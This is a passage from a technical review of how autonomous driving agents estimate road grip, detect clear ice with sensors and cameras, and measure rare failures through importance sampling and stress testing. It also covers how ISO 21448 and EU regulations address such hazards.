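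Reinforcement learning can also adjust μ during a drive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which an agent corrects the friction value used by a drifting car's controller. The agent is rewarded for keeping the car on its path, so it may choose a value that compensates for other faults in the model. That would be fine for following the path, but it would mislead another program that used the value as a measurement of the road.

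### Learning from recent driving

A neural network can adapt without producing an explicit value of μ. It learns to predict how the car will respond from a short history of steering, pedal inputs and motion. Researchers at Stanford University, led by Nathan Spielberg, demonstrated this in 2019. The university's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* reports that they trained a network on 200,000 trajectories computed from physics and on real driving on a racetrack and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle.

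On the racetrack, the car drove about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller, although the network received no explicit information about friction. In simulation, the network did better on both high and low friction, and particularly well when the two were mixed. But it performed poorly in conditions missing from its training data, so an agent's history might not prepare it for ice if it was trained only on dry roads.

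A car's recent motion gives little information about the surface until the car starts to slip, so Vertens, Dorka and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Deep Dynamics Models for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Latent Mapping*, also gave their network camera images and the sound of the tyres. During training, a driver made a small electric car slide, and the network learned which sights and sounds went with which behaviour of the car. It could then recognise a surface without the car sliding, and it stored what it had learned on a map for the next time the car passed.

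Sound is more promising than camera images for detecting clear ice, because the ice may not change the image. But tyres make the characteristic sound only once they are on the ice, so on a first visit the warning comes too late for the car to slow down beforehand. For parts of the map the car has never visited, the network learns to predict a wide range of possible motions, which is a reason to plan cautiously there.

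Newer methods also use history, but they were designed for other problems. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) condenses a sequence of observations into a few numbers that describe hidden conditions, such as how aggressively other drivers behave. Like the hidden-parameter models described earlier, it treats these conditions as constant within an episode, but grip can change mid-episode when a car reaches a patch of ice.

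*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) starts with a recurrent network that has learned to copy recorded driving from camera images, and fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning as it drives. The network can respond to what has just happened without changing its weights. Fine-tuning would be a risky way to learn about ice, because the reward changes only after a slide has begun and the agent may need many slides to improve.

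An agent that estimates grip from recent measurements has to compromise on how far back to look. Suppose it averages perfect measurements over the last 5 seconds, and it has just spent 0.75 seconds on ice (μ = 0.1) after driving on a dry road (μ = 0.8). Its estimate would still be about 0.70. Averaging over a shorter period would make the estimate respond faster, but a bump or a noisy sensor would distort it more. A learned policy can do better than a plain average by giving more weight to informative moments, provided its training included sudden changes of surface.

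### Testing the grip on purpose

A driving agent can test whether the road is slippery before it reaches a bend. *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024), an interview study with professional racing drivers, found that they explore a car's limit by making increasingly strong inputs and comparing the car's response with its usual stable behaviour. An agent can make the same comparison using the short brake test suggested earlier.

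A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds covers about 4.4 m and slows by only 0.6 m/s. On ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, it could slow down at no more than 0.98 m/s². The difference of about 1 m/s² is five times the typical accelerometer error in Ojala's simulation, so this short braking test would show the loss of grip fairly clearly.

Testing grip by braking at the limit is risky on ice because it leaves no grip for steering, which could start a slide in a bend or a strong crosswind. A gentler test at 0.8 m/s² would leave about 0.57 m/s² for steering, but the car would slow equally on both surfaces, so the agent would again have to rely on tiny differences in wheel speed.

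*Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) proposes a less noticeable test, which loads the front and rear tyres differently while the car still accelerates as the driver requested. For example, the rear wheels could brake while the front wheels pull equally hard, which loads all the tyres without changing the car's speed. Without this method, according to the paper, a driver would need an extreme acceleration of 10.8 m/s² to use all the grip of a dry road. The test can still cause a slide, and the danger is greatest if the rear tyres lose grip first.

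Davydov, Djeumou and colleagues (2025), in *First, Learn What You Don’t Know*, show how a program can choose an informative test. Their model predicts the car's motion and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The planner looks for a manoeuvre that keeps the car within set limits and has a high total of

½ log(1 + model uncertainty / measurement noise),

where both quantities are variances. If the two are equal, a measurement is worth half a bit of information, and if the model's uncertainty is three times the noise, it is worth one bit. Measurements of something the model already predicts well are worth almost nothing.

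The researchers tested this on a Toyota Supra. After one or two 4.5-second test manoeuvres, which did not have to be drifts, the car updated its model and then drifted reliably. Adapting only during the drift was sometimes too slow, because small errors in the model can quickly cause a loss of control. This is good evidence for learning about grip before a demanding manoeuvre, although the tests took place in a controlled area, where a mistake would do little harm.

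On a public road, the agent also learns little from a test about ice further on. Suppose it makes one 4.4 m brake test in every 100 m, and a 15 m patch lies at a random place. The test would touch the patch about one time in five. In the earlier speed-choice example, the agent could speed up after four ice-free sections because it always learned whether a section had ice. If it found only a fifth of the icy sections, it would have to drive 18 sections without a sign of ice before speeding up.

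## Can the hazard be detected before the car reaches it?

Another instrument may easily detect ice that an ordinary camera cannot see. In the earlier notation, the agent cannot tell a dry bend from an icy one because h(dry) = h(icy), but h depends on which sensors the designer fits and what else the agent knows. A thermometer, an infrared detector or a message from a car ahead can make the two observations differ.

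The difference must also appear early enough for the car to slow down. Slowing from 20 m/s to 7 m/s, a safe speed for the icy 50 m bend, takes about 22 m on a dry road. If the agent needs half a second to react, it must learn about the ice at least 32 m before reaching it.

### Temperature, moisture and place

A road below freezing is usually free of ice. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, analysed readings taken every minute at 121 weather stations on South Korean expressways over three winters. The road surface was at or below 0 °C for 27% of the time, and it had ice on it for 1.5% of that time. If nearly all the ice occurred at or below 0 °C, learning that the road is this cold raises the chance of ice from about 0.4% to 1.5%. With the penalties in the earlier speed-choice example, an agent should slow down at a 1.5% risk. It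 would then drive slowly for more than a quarter of the winter, although the road would be free of ice for almost all of that time.

More weather information reduces false alarms. Yi and Seo built programs that predict whether ice will form within three hours, and set each to catch about 80% of the cases where it does.

| What the program uses | False alarms per station per day | Typical warning time |
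|---|---|---|
| Road temperature | 15.7 | 157 minutes |
| Road temperature and humidity | 6.7 | 147 minutes |
| The above, plus recent cooling, moisture and freeze–thaw history | 4.0 | 151 minutes |
| The above, plus weather in the surrounding area | 1.5 | 128 minutes |

Ice formed about once every 14 days at an average station, so even the best program gave about 20 false alarms for each icing event. One cold night can probably produce several of them. At 127 other stations, the program that didn't use the surrounding weather gave 6.6 false alarms a day instead of 4.0. Those stations had no weather sensors of their own, which may explain part of the difference. "Ice" here also includes mixtures of ice and snow, which a driver could often see.

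The road's appearance before it freezes is another clue. The surface was wet just before it froze in 77% of cases and dry in only 7%. A camera can recognise a wet road, so an agent that sees one on a freezing evening has good reason to be careful. This clue is missing when ice forms from frost on a dry road.

A car's thermometer usually measures the temperature of the air, not the road, so its reading can mislead the agent. *A Novel Concrete-Based Sensor for Detection of Ice and Water* explains that black ice can form when the weather suddenly turns warm after a long cold spell. The warm air brings moisture while the road is still below freezing, so the thermometer may read several degrees above freezing as the ice forms.

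Maps can help identify where ice is most likely. According to *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost*, Canadian road authorities concentrate their monitoring on bridges and tunnel entrances. An agent with a map could slow down for a bridge without driving slowly along the open road before it. It could also use the sun's position to work out which bends have been in shade all morning. These clues help the agent estimate how likely ice is on a stretch of road, but they do not show where individual patches are.

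### Infrared and polarised light

Water, ice and snow absorb near-infrared light differently, so a sensor can tell them apart by shining two or three wavelengths on the road and comparing how much of each comes back. *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system using wavelengths of 1,310 and 1,550 nanometres that recognised water, snow and ice with over 90% accuracy. Another system, in use on several Chinese highways, reportedly reached 100%, though no sensor is likely to be that accurate in all conditions.

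The main difficulty for a car is range. One system in the review worked up to 3 to 5 m away. If a car travelling at 20 m/s got a warning 5 m before the ice and immediately braked as hard as a dry road allows, it would still reach the ice at about 18 m/s. The returning light weakens with the square of the distance, and sunlight, shadows and the viewing angle also affect the reading. Commercial sensors for cars mostly measure the road close to the vehicle. Sensors on roadside masts have a longer range and could send their readings to approaching cars, but they are more expensive and each covers only one place.

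Thermal cameras detect infrared light that the road itself gives off. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* notes that these cameras measure only surface temperature, which makes it hard to distinguish a frozen road from one that is cold but not frozen.

Polarisation offers another way to detect ice. Light reflected from a smooth surface vibrates mostly in one direction, and the effect is strongest at Brewster's angle, whose tangent equals the material's refractive index. This angle is about 53.1° from the vertical for water and 52.6° for ice. A detector that relied on this half-degree difference would need extremely precise mounting. If it were mounted 1.4 m above the ground, it would also have to be aimed at a spot less than 2 m ahead.

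Measuring how strongly the light is polarised is more practical. In one experiment that Ma and colleagues describe, polarisation was strongest on ice, weaker on a wet surface and weakest on a dry one. The method identified the surface correctly 90% of the time, but someone had to turn the filter by hand. Most such devices are still prototypes. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (Nguyen, Milford and Mahony, 2017) reports detecting and tracking water ahead of a car over about 2 km of driving. The result suggests polarisation can work at useful distances, but a car on a winter road also needs to detect whether the water has frozen.

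Radar works in fog and darkness, and its echoes change with the road surface. However, Ma and colleagues found few studies that use it to detect surface conditions, and they consider its ability to recognise water, ice and snow limited.

### What an ordinary camera can recognise

Some clear ice leaves a trace in a camera image. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) includes a category for wet, snowy roads with possible black ice, described as having "a faint shine or frosty gloss". But wet roads shine too, and Smolyakov and Burnaev say in *Software System for Road Condition Forecast Correction* (2020) that ordinary video cameras struggle to detect black ice.

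The published accuracy of camera programs is high. Ma and colleagues cite two programs that classified road surfaces correctly 92% and 97% of the time. But an "ice" category can include white, rough and snow-covered ice, which are all much easier to see than clear ice. The image collection used in *RoadFormer* (2025) has only one ice category. Separate accuracy figures for clear ice are hard to find, so the high overall figures are weak evidence that a camera could warn of it.

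Other programs estimate grip directly. In *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, Ojala and Seppänen (2023) trained a network on images from a windscreen camera, paired with readings from an optical sensor that measured the road under the bumper. On a scale from 0 (slippery) to 1 (good grip), the network's average error was 0.078. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) used images from Finnish roadside cameras and got an average error of 0.150, an error they call "still quite notable".

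A network can have a low average error and still fail completely on clear ice. If 1% of the images show clear ice and the network mistakes all of them for dry road, the average error rises by only about 0.009.

The network of Ojala and Seppänen also estimates its uncertainty, but it represents the possible grip values with a bell curve, which has only one peak. Suppose that, among images that look the same, 99% show dry road with a grip value of 0.9 and 1% show ice with a value of 0.05. The best-fitting curve has an average of about 0.89 and a standard deviation of about 0.085. Ice is then about ten standard deviations below the average, so the curve gives it almost no probability. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (2025) derives a distribution of grip from predicted surface types, which could allow a separate peak for ice. Its test drives were on snow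 and slush, so they do not show whether the program would give clear ice the right probability.

### A safety margin based on what the camera shows

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a car's safety limits using a vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface in the front-camera image as dry, wet or snowy. It also labels the weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. A separate controller, which chooses steering and acceleration 20 times a second, must keep the combined braking and cornering force within the limit set by that coefficient. It also accounts for upcoming curves, slowing the car before it enters them.

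The researchers tested the system in the CARLA simulator at three speeds on each of two maps, with three runs at each speed. They compared it with two fixed controllers. One had no safety limits, and the other had the new system's limits but always assumed a dry road and good visibility. On snow without other traffic, the new system completed all 18 runs, while each fixed controller completed only the 6 at the lowest speed on each map. When a car ahead braked hard to a stop on snow, the new system again completed all 18 runs, compared with 9 for the fixed controller with limits and 1 for the one without.

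This is good evidence that a car drives more safely when its assumed friction is correct. It is weaker evidence that a camera can supply the correct value, because the researchers had laid a snow texture over the simulated road, and the model identified the surface correctly 99% of the time only after extra training on images from the same simulator. They also did not test a controller that always assumed snow, which might have completed the snow runs too but would have been unnecessarily slow on dry roads.

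Clear ice is invisible, unlike snow, and the model has no label for it, so it would have to classify an icy road as dry or wet. If it chose "wet", the friction limit would allow up to 14 m/s in the 50 m bend, twice the safe speed on ice with μ = 0.1. The formal safety guarantee does not cover this error because it assumes that the friction value is correct. A designer could add a label for possible ice and base it partly on temperature and location, but the system would then need accurate estimates of the probability of ice as well as good images.

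### How much is it worth to know the friction?

In the *SceneFactory* comparison described earlier, agents with and without friction information completed almost the same share of their drives on a moderately wet road, but the informed agent's closest encounters were less dangerous. The paper suggests that this agent had learned to brake more gently.

Part of that difference also existed on dry roads, where the braking needed to avoid a crash averaged 37.1 m/s² for the informed agent and 50.2 m/s² for the other. On the wet road, the average fell for the informed agent and rose for the other, so the gap grew from 13 to 31 m/s². This increase is better evidence than the wet-road gap alone that the informed agent adapted to the wet road, since a general difference in driving style would have affected both surfaces.

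Completion rates were a poor test of the information's value. The wet road had a friction coefficient of 0.86, slightly more than the 0.8 used for a good dry road in the examples here, so an agent could reach its destination without changing its behaviour much. Collisions did not end a drive, so an agent could crash and still count as successful. On a flooded road with a coefficient of about 0.001, both agents completed only about 8% of their drives, since knowing the friction does not help when the car can hardly steer or brake.

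Knowing the friction helps when it changes what the agent should do and the agent can still do it. In the earlier bend with three possible surfaces, knowing the surface in advance raised the average return from 5.7 to 9.8 and prevented all crashes. Roads with friction coefficients of about 0.1 to 0.4, between those two wet roads, would make a better test. The agent with the information had also met wet roads in only 10% of its training worlds, which the paper gives as a reason completion rates did not improve.

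### Other cars and shared warnings

An agent can detect ice by watching the car ahead. At 15 m/s, an agent that follows two seconds behind has 30 m of road in front of it. It needs about 11 m of dry road to slow to 7 m/s, so it has time to react if it sees the car ahead slide. If the car ahead crosses normally, the agent learns much less, because a car that barely brakes or steers can cross ice without slipping. The agent can't use this method when there is no car ahead, such as when it is the first on the road in the morning.

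Cars can also report slippery places to each other. A report of a slide is strong evidence of ice, but a lack of reports means little until several cars have passed. If each car has a one-in-five chance of noticing a patch, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten cars will notice it, assuming their chances are independent. Reports also go out of date. Yi and Seo found that cooling within the last half hour or so was the most useful for recognising when ice forms, so a two-hour-old report of good grip is weak evidence that a cooling road is still free of ice.

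Waymo's October 2025 company statement, *Creating an all-weather Driver*, says that its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and also draw conclusions from how other road users behave. When they detect less grip, they adjust their speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo says that each car also shares the weather data it collects with the rest of the fleet in the city.

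The statement gives no accuracy figures and leaves unclear whether "ice" includes clear ice on dark asphalt, how far ahead the cars can recognise ice, and how quickly a warning reaches the others. The approach is plausible, especially for a fleet that drives the same streets all day, but the statement alone is not evidence that it works for clear ice.

Road authorities can warn any car. According to *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost*, a system in Wyoming analyses weather and road data and warns drivers through electronic signs. An agent that can read such a sign, or receive the same message by radio, doesn't need its own ice sensor. At some vulnerable places in Germany and Austria, sensors trigger sprayers that spread brine as soon as the road begins to freeze.

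### False alarms and missed ice

A false alarm makes the car slow down unnecessarily, and a missed patch can cause a crash. Suppose each section of a route has a 0.2% chance of ice, independently of the others. With the rewards from the speed-choice example, the agent should slow down if the risk exceeds 0.1%. The table shows how well the agent can do with different sensors if it knows their error rates.

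| Share of ice detected | False alarms on ice-free sections | Risk of ice when there is no alarm | Average saving over 100 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | 0.20% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.10% | 0 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.02% | 78 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.03% | 60 |
| 99% | 20% | 0.003% | 78 |

The sensor that detects half of the ice does not help here, because even when it gives no alarm, the risk is slightly above the threshold and the agent should still drive slowly. A sensor that detects 99% of the ice but gives ten times as many false alarms is as useful as one that detects 90%. False alarms would matter more if the penalty for hitting ice were smaller.

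Trusting a poor sensor can be worse than having none. Suppose a camera program detects 90% of the ice in its tests, but most of that ice is white, and the program detects only 10% of clear ice. On a route where all the ice is clear, an agent that relies on the test result will drive fast whenever there is no alarm. It will lose about 82 units over 100 sections, whereas an agent without a sensor would drive slowly and lose nothing. Checking more images of the same patch will not help much if the ice is equally invisible in all of them.

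False alarms have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A car that brakes suddenly on a clear motorway may surprise the driver behind, and passengers may lose patience with a service that keeps slowing down. The response can depend on the strength of the warning. A forecast two hours ahead gives an operator time to choose another route or delay a trip, and a weak warning on the road may justify a gentle brake test on a straight stretch.

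An agent trained in a simulator also has to learn how far to trust its sensor. If the simulated sensor never misses ice, the agent will learn to drive fast whenever the sensor gives no alarm, and it will do the same on a real road. The simulated sensor therefore needs realistic error rates, measured on clear ice.

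## How can failures on rare hidden hazards be measured before deployment?

An agent that handles ice badly can still score very well in a test, because most tests contain hardly any ice. Suppose a car meets clear ice once every 10,000 miles on average, and one agent always keeps control on it while another always loses control. If a test awards one point per mile and deducts 100 for each loss of control, the first agent scores 10,000 points in 10,000 miles and the second about 9,900. Ordinary variation in traffic could hide this 1% difference. A 1,000-mile test would contain no ice about nine times in ten, and the two agents would then look equally safe. In the icy racing game, too, two training methods scored nearly the same at the true ice rate but very differently on icier tracks.

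Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that even very long tests can miss rare failures. They trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing over about 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. Ordinary testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not show which of those was the most reliable.

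### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with ice end in a loss of control. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n encounters in a row without a loss of control would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 encounters without a loss of control therefore give 95% confidence. If cars meet ice once every 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles of driving. One loss of control raises the number needed to about 4,700 encounters, or 47 million miles.

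By the same reasoning, showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 30 million miles in 300 days, but the only miles that count are those on roads with that much ice. If the company changes the agent's policy in the meantime, it has to argue that the earlier miles still apply. The cars' logs will also miss many of the times a car crosses ice without incident, because a car can drive straight over ice without detecting it.

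Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this difficulty is the main obstacle to making driverless cars safe. Dangerous events are rare, and the situations in which they occur involve a very large number of variables, and each problem makes the other worse. If ice is dangerous only in certain combinations of bend, speed, tyre wear and traffic, a tester needs many icy drives to come across those combinations even once. Liu and Feng compare this to detecting a rare disease, where a program has few cases to learn from and many measurements to search through.

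Rarity is less of a problem for measuring failures on clear ice than for many other dangers, because engineers know roughly what ice does to a tyre and can simulate it as often as they like. They then have to work out what the simulated crashes imply for a real road, where ice is much rarer.

### Simulating extra ice and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* makes a rare condition common in the test and then gives each result a weight that undoes the change. If p(x) is how often condition x occurs in reality and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, each run gets the weight p(x)/q(x). With C equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk over n runs is

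(1/n) · Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · C.

Suppose 0.1% of real drives encounter ice, and a tester simulates 1,000 drives, half of them with ice. The tester weights each icy drive by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each dry drive by 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 30 of the icy drives end in a crash and none of the dry ones do, the estimated risk is 30 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00006 per drive, or 6 crashes in 100,000 drives.

Chance could move the count of 30 crashes by about ten either way, so the result is accurate to within about a third. At the true ice rate, 1,000 simulated drives would include on average one icy drive and most likely no crash. The tester would need about 500,000 drives to see 30 crashes.

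Weights like these cancel much of the benefit of adding extra ice in training, because they reduce how much the agent learns from each slide. They don't cause this problem in testing, where the accuracy of the result depends mainly on how many crashes the tester observes.

However, 500 dry drives are too few to measure the risk on dry roads. By the rule above, 500 drives without a crash show only that the dry risk is below 0.006, which is 100 times the risk from ice. A single dry crash would have added 0.002 to the estimate. The estimate of 0.00006 therefore covers only the risk that ice adds, and the tester needs a separate, much longer test for dry roads.

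Uesato and colleagues prove that the most accurate estimate of the failure rate comes from sampling each condition in proportion to p(x)·√f(x), where p(x) is how often the condition occurs and f(x) is the chance of failure under it. Suppose one drive in a thousand is icy, and the agent crashes on 6% of icy drives and one in a million dry ones. Ice should then appear in about 20% of the simulated drives. Raising that to half would make the estimate less accurate, because each rare dry crash carries a large weight in it.

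Weights also become harder to manage when the tester changes the probabilities of many events in the same drive, because the weights multiply. Suppose a drive has ten sections, each with a 0.1% chance of ice, and the tester raises each chance to 50%. A drive that stays dry throughout has a weight of 1.998¹⁰, or about 1,000, and one unrelated crash on such a drive would dominate the estimate. It is better to add ice in a few places where it matters, such as bends.

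### Wrong ice rates and wrong tyres

If the true ice rate is 0.3% rather than the assumed 0.1%, the real risk is three times the estimate. This error is easy to correct because the simulated crashes are still valid and only their weights need to change. If the tester publishes both the ice rate and the share of icy drives that end in a crash (6% here), an operator in a colder city can substitute its own ice rate.

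Errors in the physics are worse. Suppose the simulator gives ice a friction coefficient of 0.2, but the ice on the real road has 0.1. In the 50 m bend from the earlier examples, the highest safe speed is 9.9 m/s in the simulator and 7.0 m/s on the road. An agent that takes the bend at 9 m/s gets through every simulated drive but slides off on every real patch of ice. Because the tester counts no crashes, the estimated crash rate is zero whatever weights the tester chooses, and more runs would only increase the tester's confidence in that false result.

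The method also requires every condition that can cause a failure to have some chance of appearing in the test for the formula to be correct on average. A simulator with a fixed friction coefficient breaks this rule because it leaves out every slippery surface. Scattering ice evenly along the road is a subtler mistake, since real ice collects on bridges and in shade. The test may then have the right overall rate of ice but far too little in dangerous bends.

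### Searching for failures

A tester who does not know which conditions are dangerous can let a program look for them. Uesato and colleagues did this for an agent in the racing simulator TORCS, counting any collision with a wall as a failure:

1. They kept a record of the agent's crashes during training, when it was weaker and crashed more often.
2. They trained a network on this record to predict the chance of a crash from the shape of the track.
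3. They drew a batch of random tracks, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it crashed.

Random testing took about 1,000 drives to find a crash for a typical agent, while the guided search took five. The search took 1.1 minutes of computing time, plus 5 minutes to train the network, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing. The researchers also used the network's predictions to choose drives for importance sampling. They needed 750 drives to estimate the true risk to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

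The tracks differed only in shape, so the experiment provides no evidence about grip. A tester could add the position of the ice to the network's inputs, but the search depends on the weaker agents having failed in much the same ways as the finished one. If the agent never encountered ice in training, its record contains no slides on ice that would lead the network to direct the search there.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way an agent can fail. A second program, usually trained by reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances in the simulator. It receives a large reward if the agent fails and a penalty for each disturbance, usually the negative natural logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A patch of ice with a probability of 0.1% carries a penalty of 6.9, while two independent disturbances with a probability of 1% each carry a total penalty of 9.2. The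 program therefore receives a higher total reward for a crash caused by the ice than for one that requires both of the other disturbances.

Researchers first developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance. In 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. A tester could add friction to these disturbances. But the method finds likely failures without calculating the total risk, and Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to return to failures already found and leave others unexplored. For example, a program that has found crashes at one icy bend may keep producing variations on them.

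### Dangerous traffic on a dry road

Most research on finding rare failures varies the traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the vehicles around the tested car to create dangerous situations. Because ordinary driving is almost always uneventful, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The surrounding vehicles learned to behave normally most of the time and act dangerously only at critical moments, which also keeps the importance weights under control. The method measured crash risk 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They also used it on test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles.

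*VP-AutoTest* (2025) also mixes real and virtual vehicles. When the tested car copes well, the platform makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive, with sudden braking, repeated lane changes and driving across lane markings. Such a platform could be useful for ice, because testing a real car on a real slippery surface requires no tyre model, and a collision with a virtual vehicle does no damage. But the adversarial tests do not change the road.

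Many of these studies measure danger by *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often the shortest time to collision in a drive falls below a set limit, so near misses also provide information. But time to collision does not account for grip. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m behind a stationary one, has a time to collision of 3 seconds on any surface. It needs about 25 m to brake to a stop on a dry road and about 204 m on ice. A search guided by time to collision would rate the two situations as equally dangerous until the car began to slide. Comparing the braking the car needs with the braking the road allows would distinguish them immediately.

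Generated driving video with added snow or rain can test whether the agent recognises bad weather. It can also test whether the agent can stay on the road, but only if the added weather changes the friction under the tyres, as it does in Chen and colleagues' muSync-GS.

| Work | What changes from one test to the next | Does the road's grip change? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Shape of the track | No |
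| *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* | Traffic and the behaviour of other vehicles | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Behaviour of surrounding vehicles | No |
| *VP-AutoTest*, adversarial tests | Behaviour of surrounding vehicles | No |
| muSync-GS | Water on the road, in both picture and physics | Yes |
| SceneFactory-3D | Friction and slope | Yes |

The methods in the first four rows could include grip as a variable, and their statistics would work the same way. But the large savings in test time described above come from varying track shapes or traffic, so they are not evidence of progress on ice.

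To test an agent on clear ice, a tester can run each scene twice, once dry and once with ice, and compare the outcomes. This does not require generated images, since the picture has to stay the same in both runs. SceneFactory-3D already allows such comparisons. The paired runs also help check the simulator, because the agent should drive the same way in both until its tyres touch the ice. If it regularly slows down earlier in the icy run, something in the simulated image or sensor data reveals the ice, and the result will not carry over to a real road.

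### How ISO 21448 treats unknown conditions

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that are dangerous even when they work as designed, for example because a working camera cannot show ice. A broken camera falls under a different standard, ISO 26262.

ISO's 2021 draft of the standard uses the term *functional insufficiency* for a gap in a system's specification or a limit on its performance. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Clear ice is one such condition. The camera's inability to show the ice is a performance limit, and a rule that sets the car's speed without considering grip is a gap in the specification.

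The standard divides driving situations into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A hazard is unknown if the developer is unaware of it, and hidden if the agent cannot observe it. Clear ice is therefore a known hazard under the standard, even though it is invisible to the camera, and a developer has to evaluate it directly. A new road coating that becomes slippery in drizzle would be an unknown hazard if nobody had yet noticed the effect.

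Developers cannot write a test for a condition they have not thought of. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, they must show that the system is safe in known situations and that the chance of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is low enough. Long road tests and varied simulations can provide evidence, and the draft also calls for monitoring after the cars are in use. Waymo's recall over flooded roads came from that later stage.

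Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 hazardous events and 20 kinds have occurred only once, about 0.2% of further events will be of a new kind. With one hazardous event per 1,000 miles, the fleet would meet a new kind about once in 500,000 miles. This works only if the records distinguish the kinds. If a log doesn't record grip, a slide on oil and a slide on ice may look like the same event.

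The standard is not intended for established systems such as stability control, which have their own tests. It therefore covers how a driving agent chooses its speed before reaching ice, but excludes much of the equipment that limits a slide.

### What the rules require about the road surface

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as driving within a set area or between fixed points. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the car may operate, known as its *operational design domain*. The test site's characteristics must match those conditions, and the regulation gives the friction value as its example.

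The regulation sets no friction value. Its lane-keeping test covers different speeds and curves but does not specify a sudden loss of grip. If a condition can occur within the domain but nobody tests it, the manufacturer must show in some other way that the car can handle it. Simulation may help with situations that are hard to stage if the manufacturer has checked the simulator against physical tests, but it cannot replace the required track and road tests.

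One of the braking requirements is impossible to meet on ice. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if there is enough time to do so by braking at 6 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the car must therefore avoid a collision whenever the cut-in leaves more than 1.64 seconds to impact. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it would need about 8.7 seconds. The regulation nevertheless applies the requirement "independently of environmental conditions". A manufacturer may depart from such values if it documents its reasons and shows that the car is free of unreasonable risk.

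A manufacturer could also exclude icy roads from the operational design domain. The car must then recognise when it is about to leave the domain, which it cannot do if the ice is invisible. The regulation's open-ended list of conditions for a car to recognise includes rain, snow, fog, light and road markings, but does not mention friction or temperature. A limit that the car can detect, such as a minimum road temperature, would be much easier to enforce than a ban on ice.

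The regulation requires manufacturers to show that the car does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. If the manufacturer and the authority treat ice as a separate scenario, good results on dry roads cannot make up for bad ones on ice.

The regulation suggests limiting the overall risk to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing that cars meet this limit through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 cars running day and night. Ice alone could account for more than half of the limit. At an average of 30 mph, a car that meets ice every 10,000 miles does so every 333 hours. If 1 in 1,000 encounters led to a crash, and 2 in 100 crashes were fatal, as in the South Korean figures for icy roads, ice would cause 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

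Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 to add provisions for automated valet parking. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a wider set of rules, the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations notice (2026), the countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

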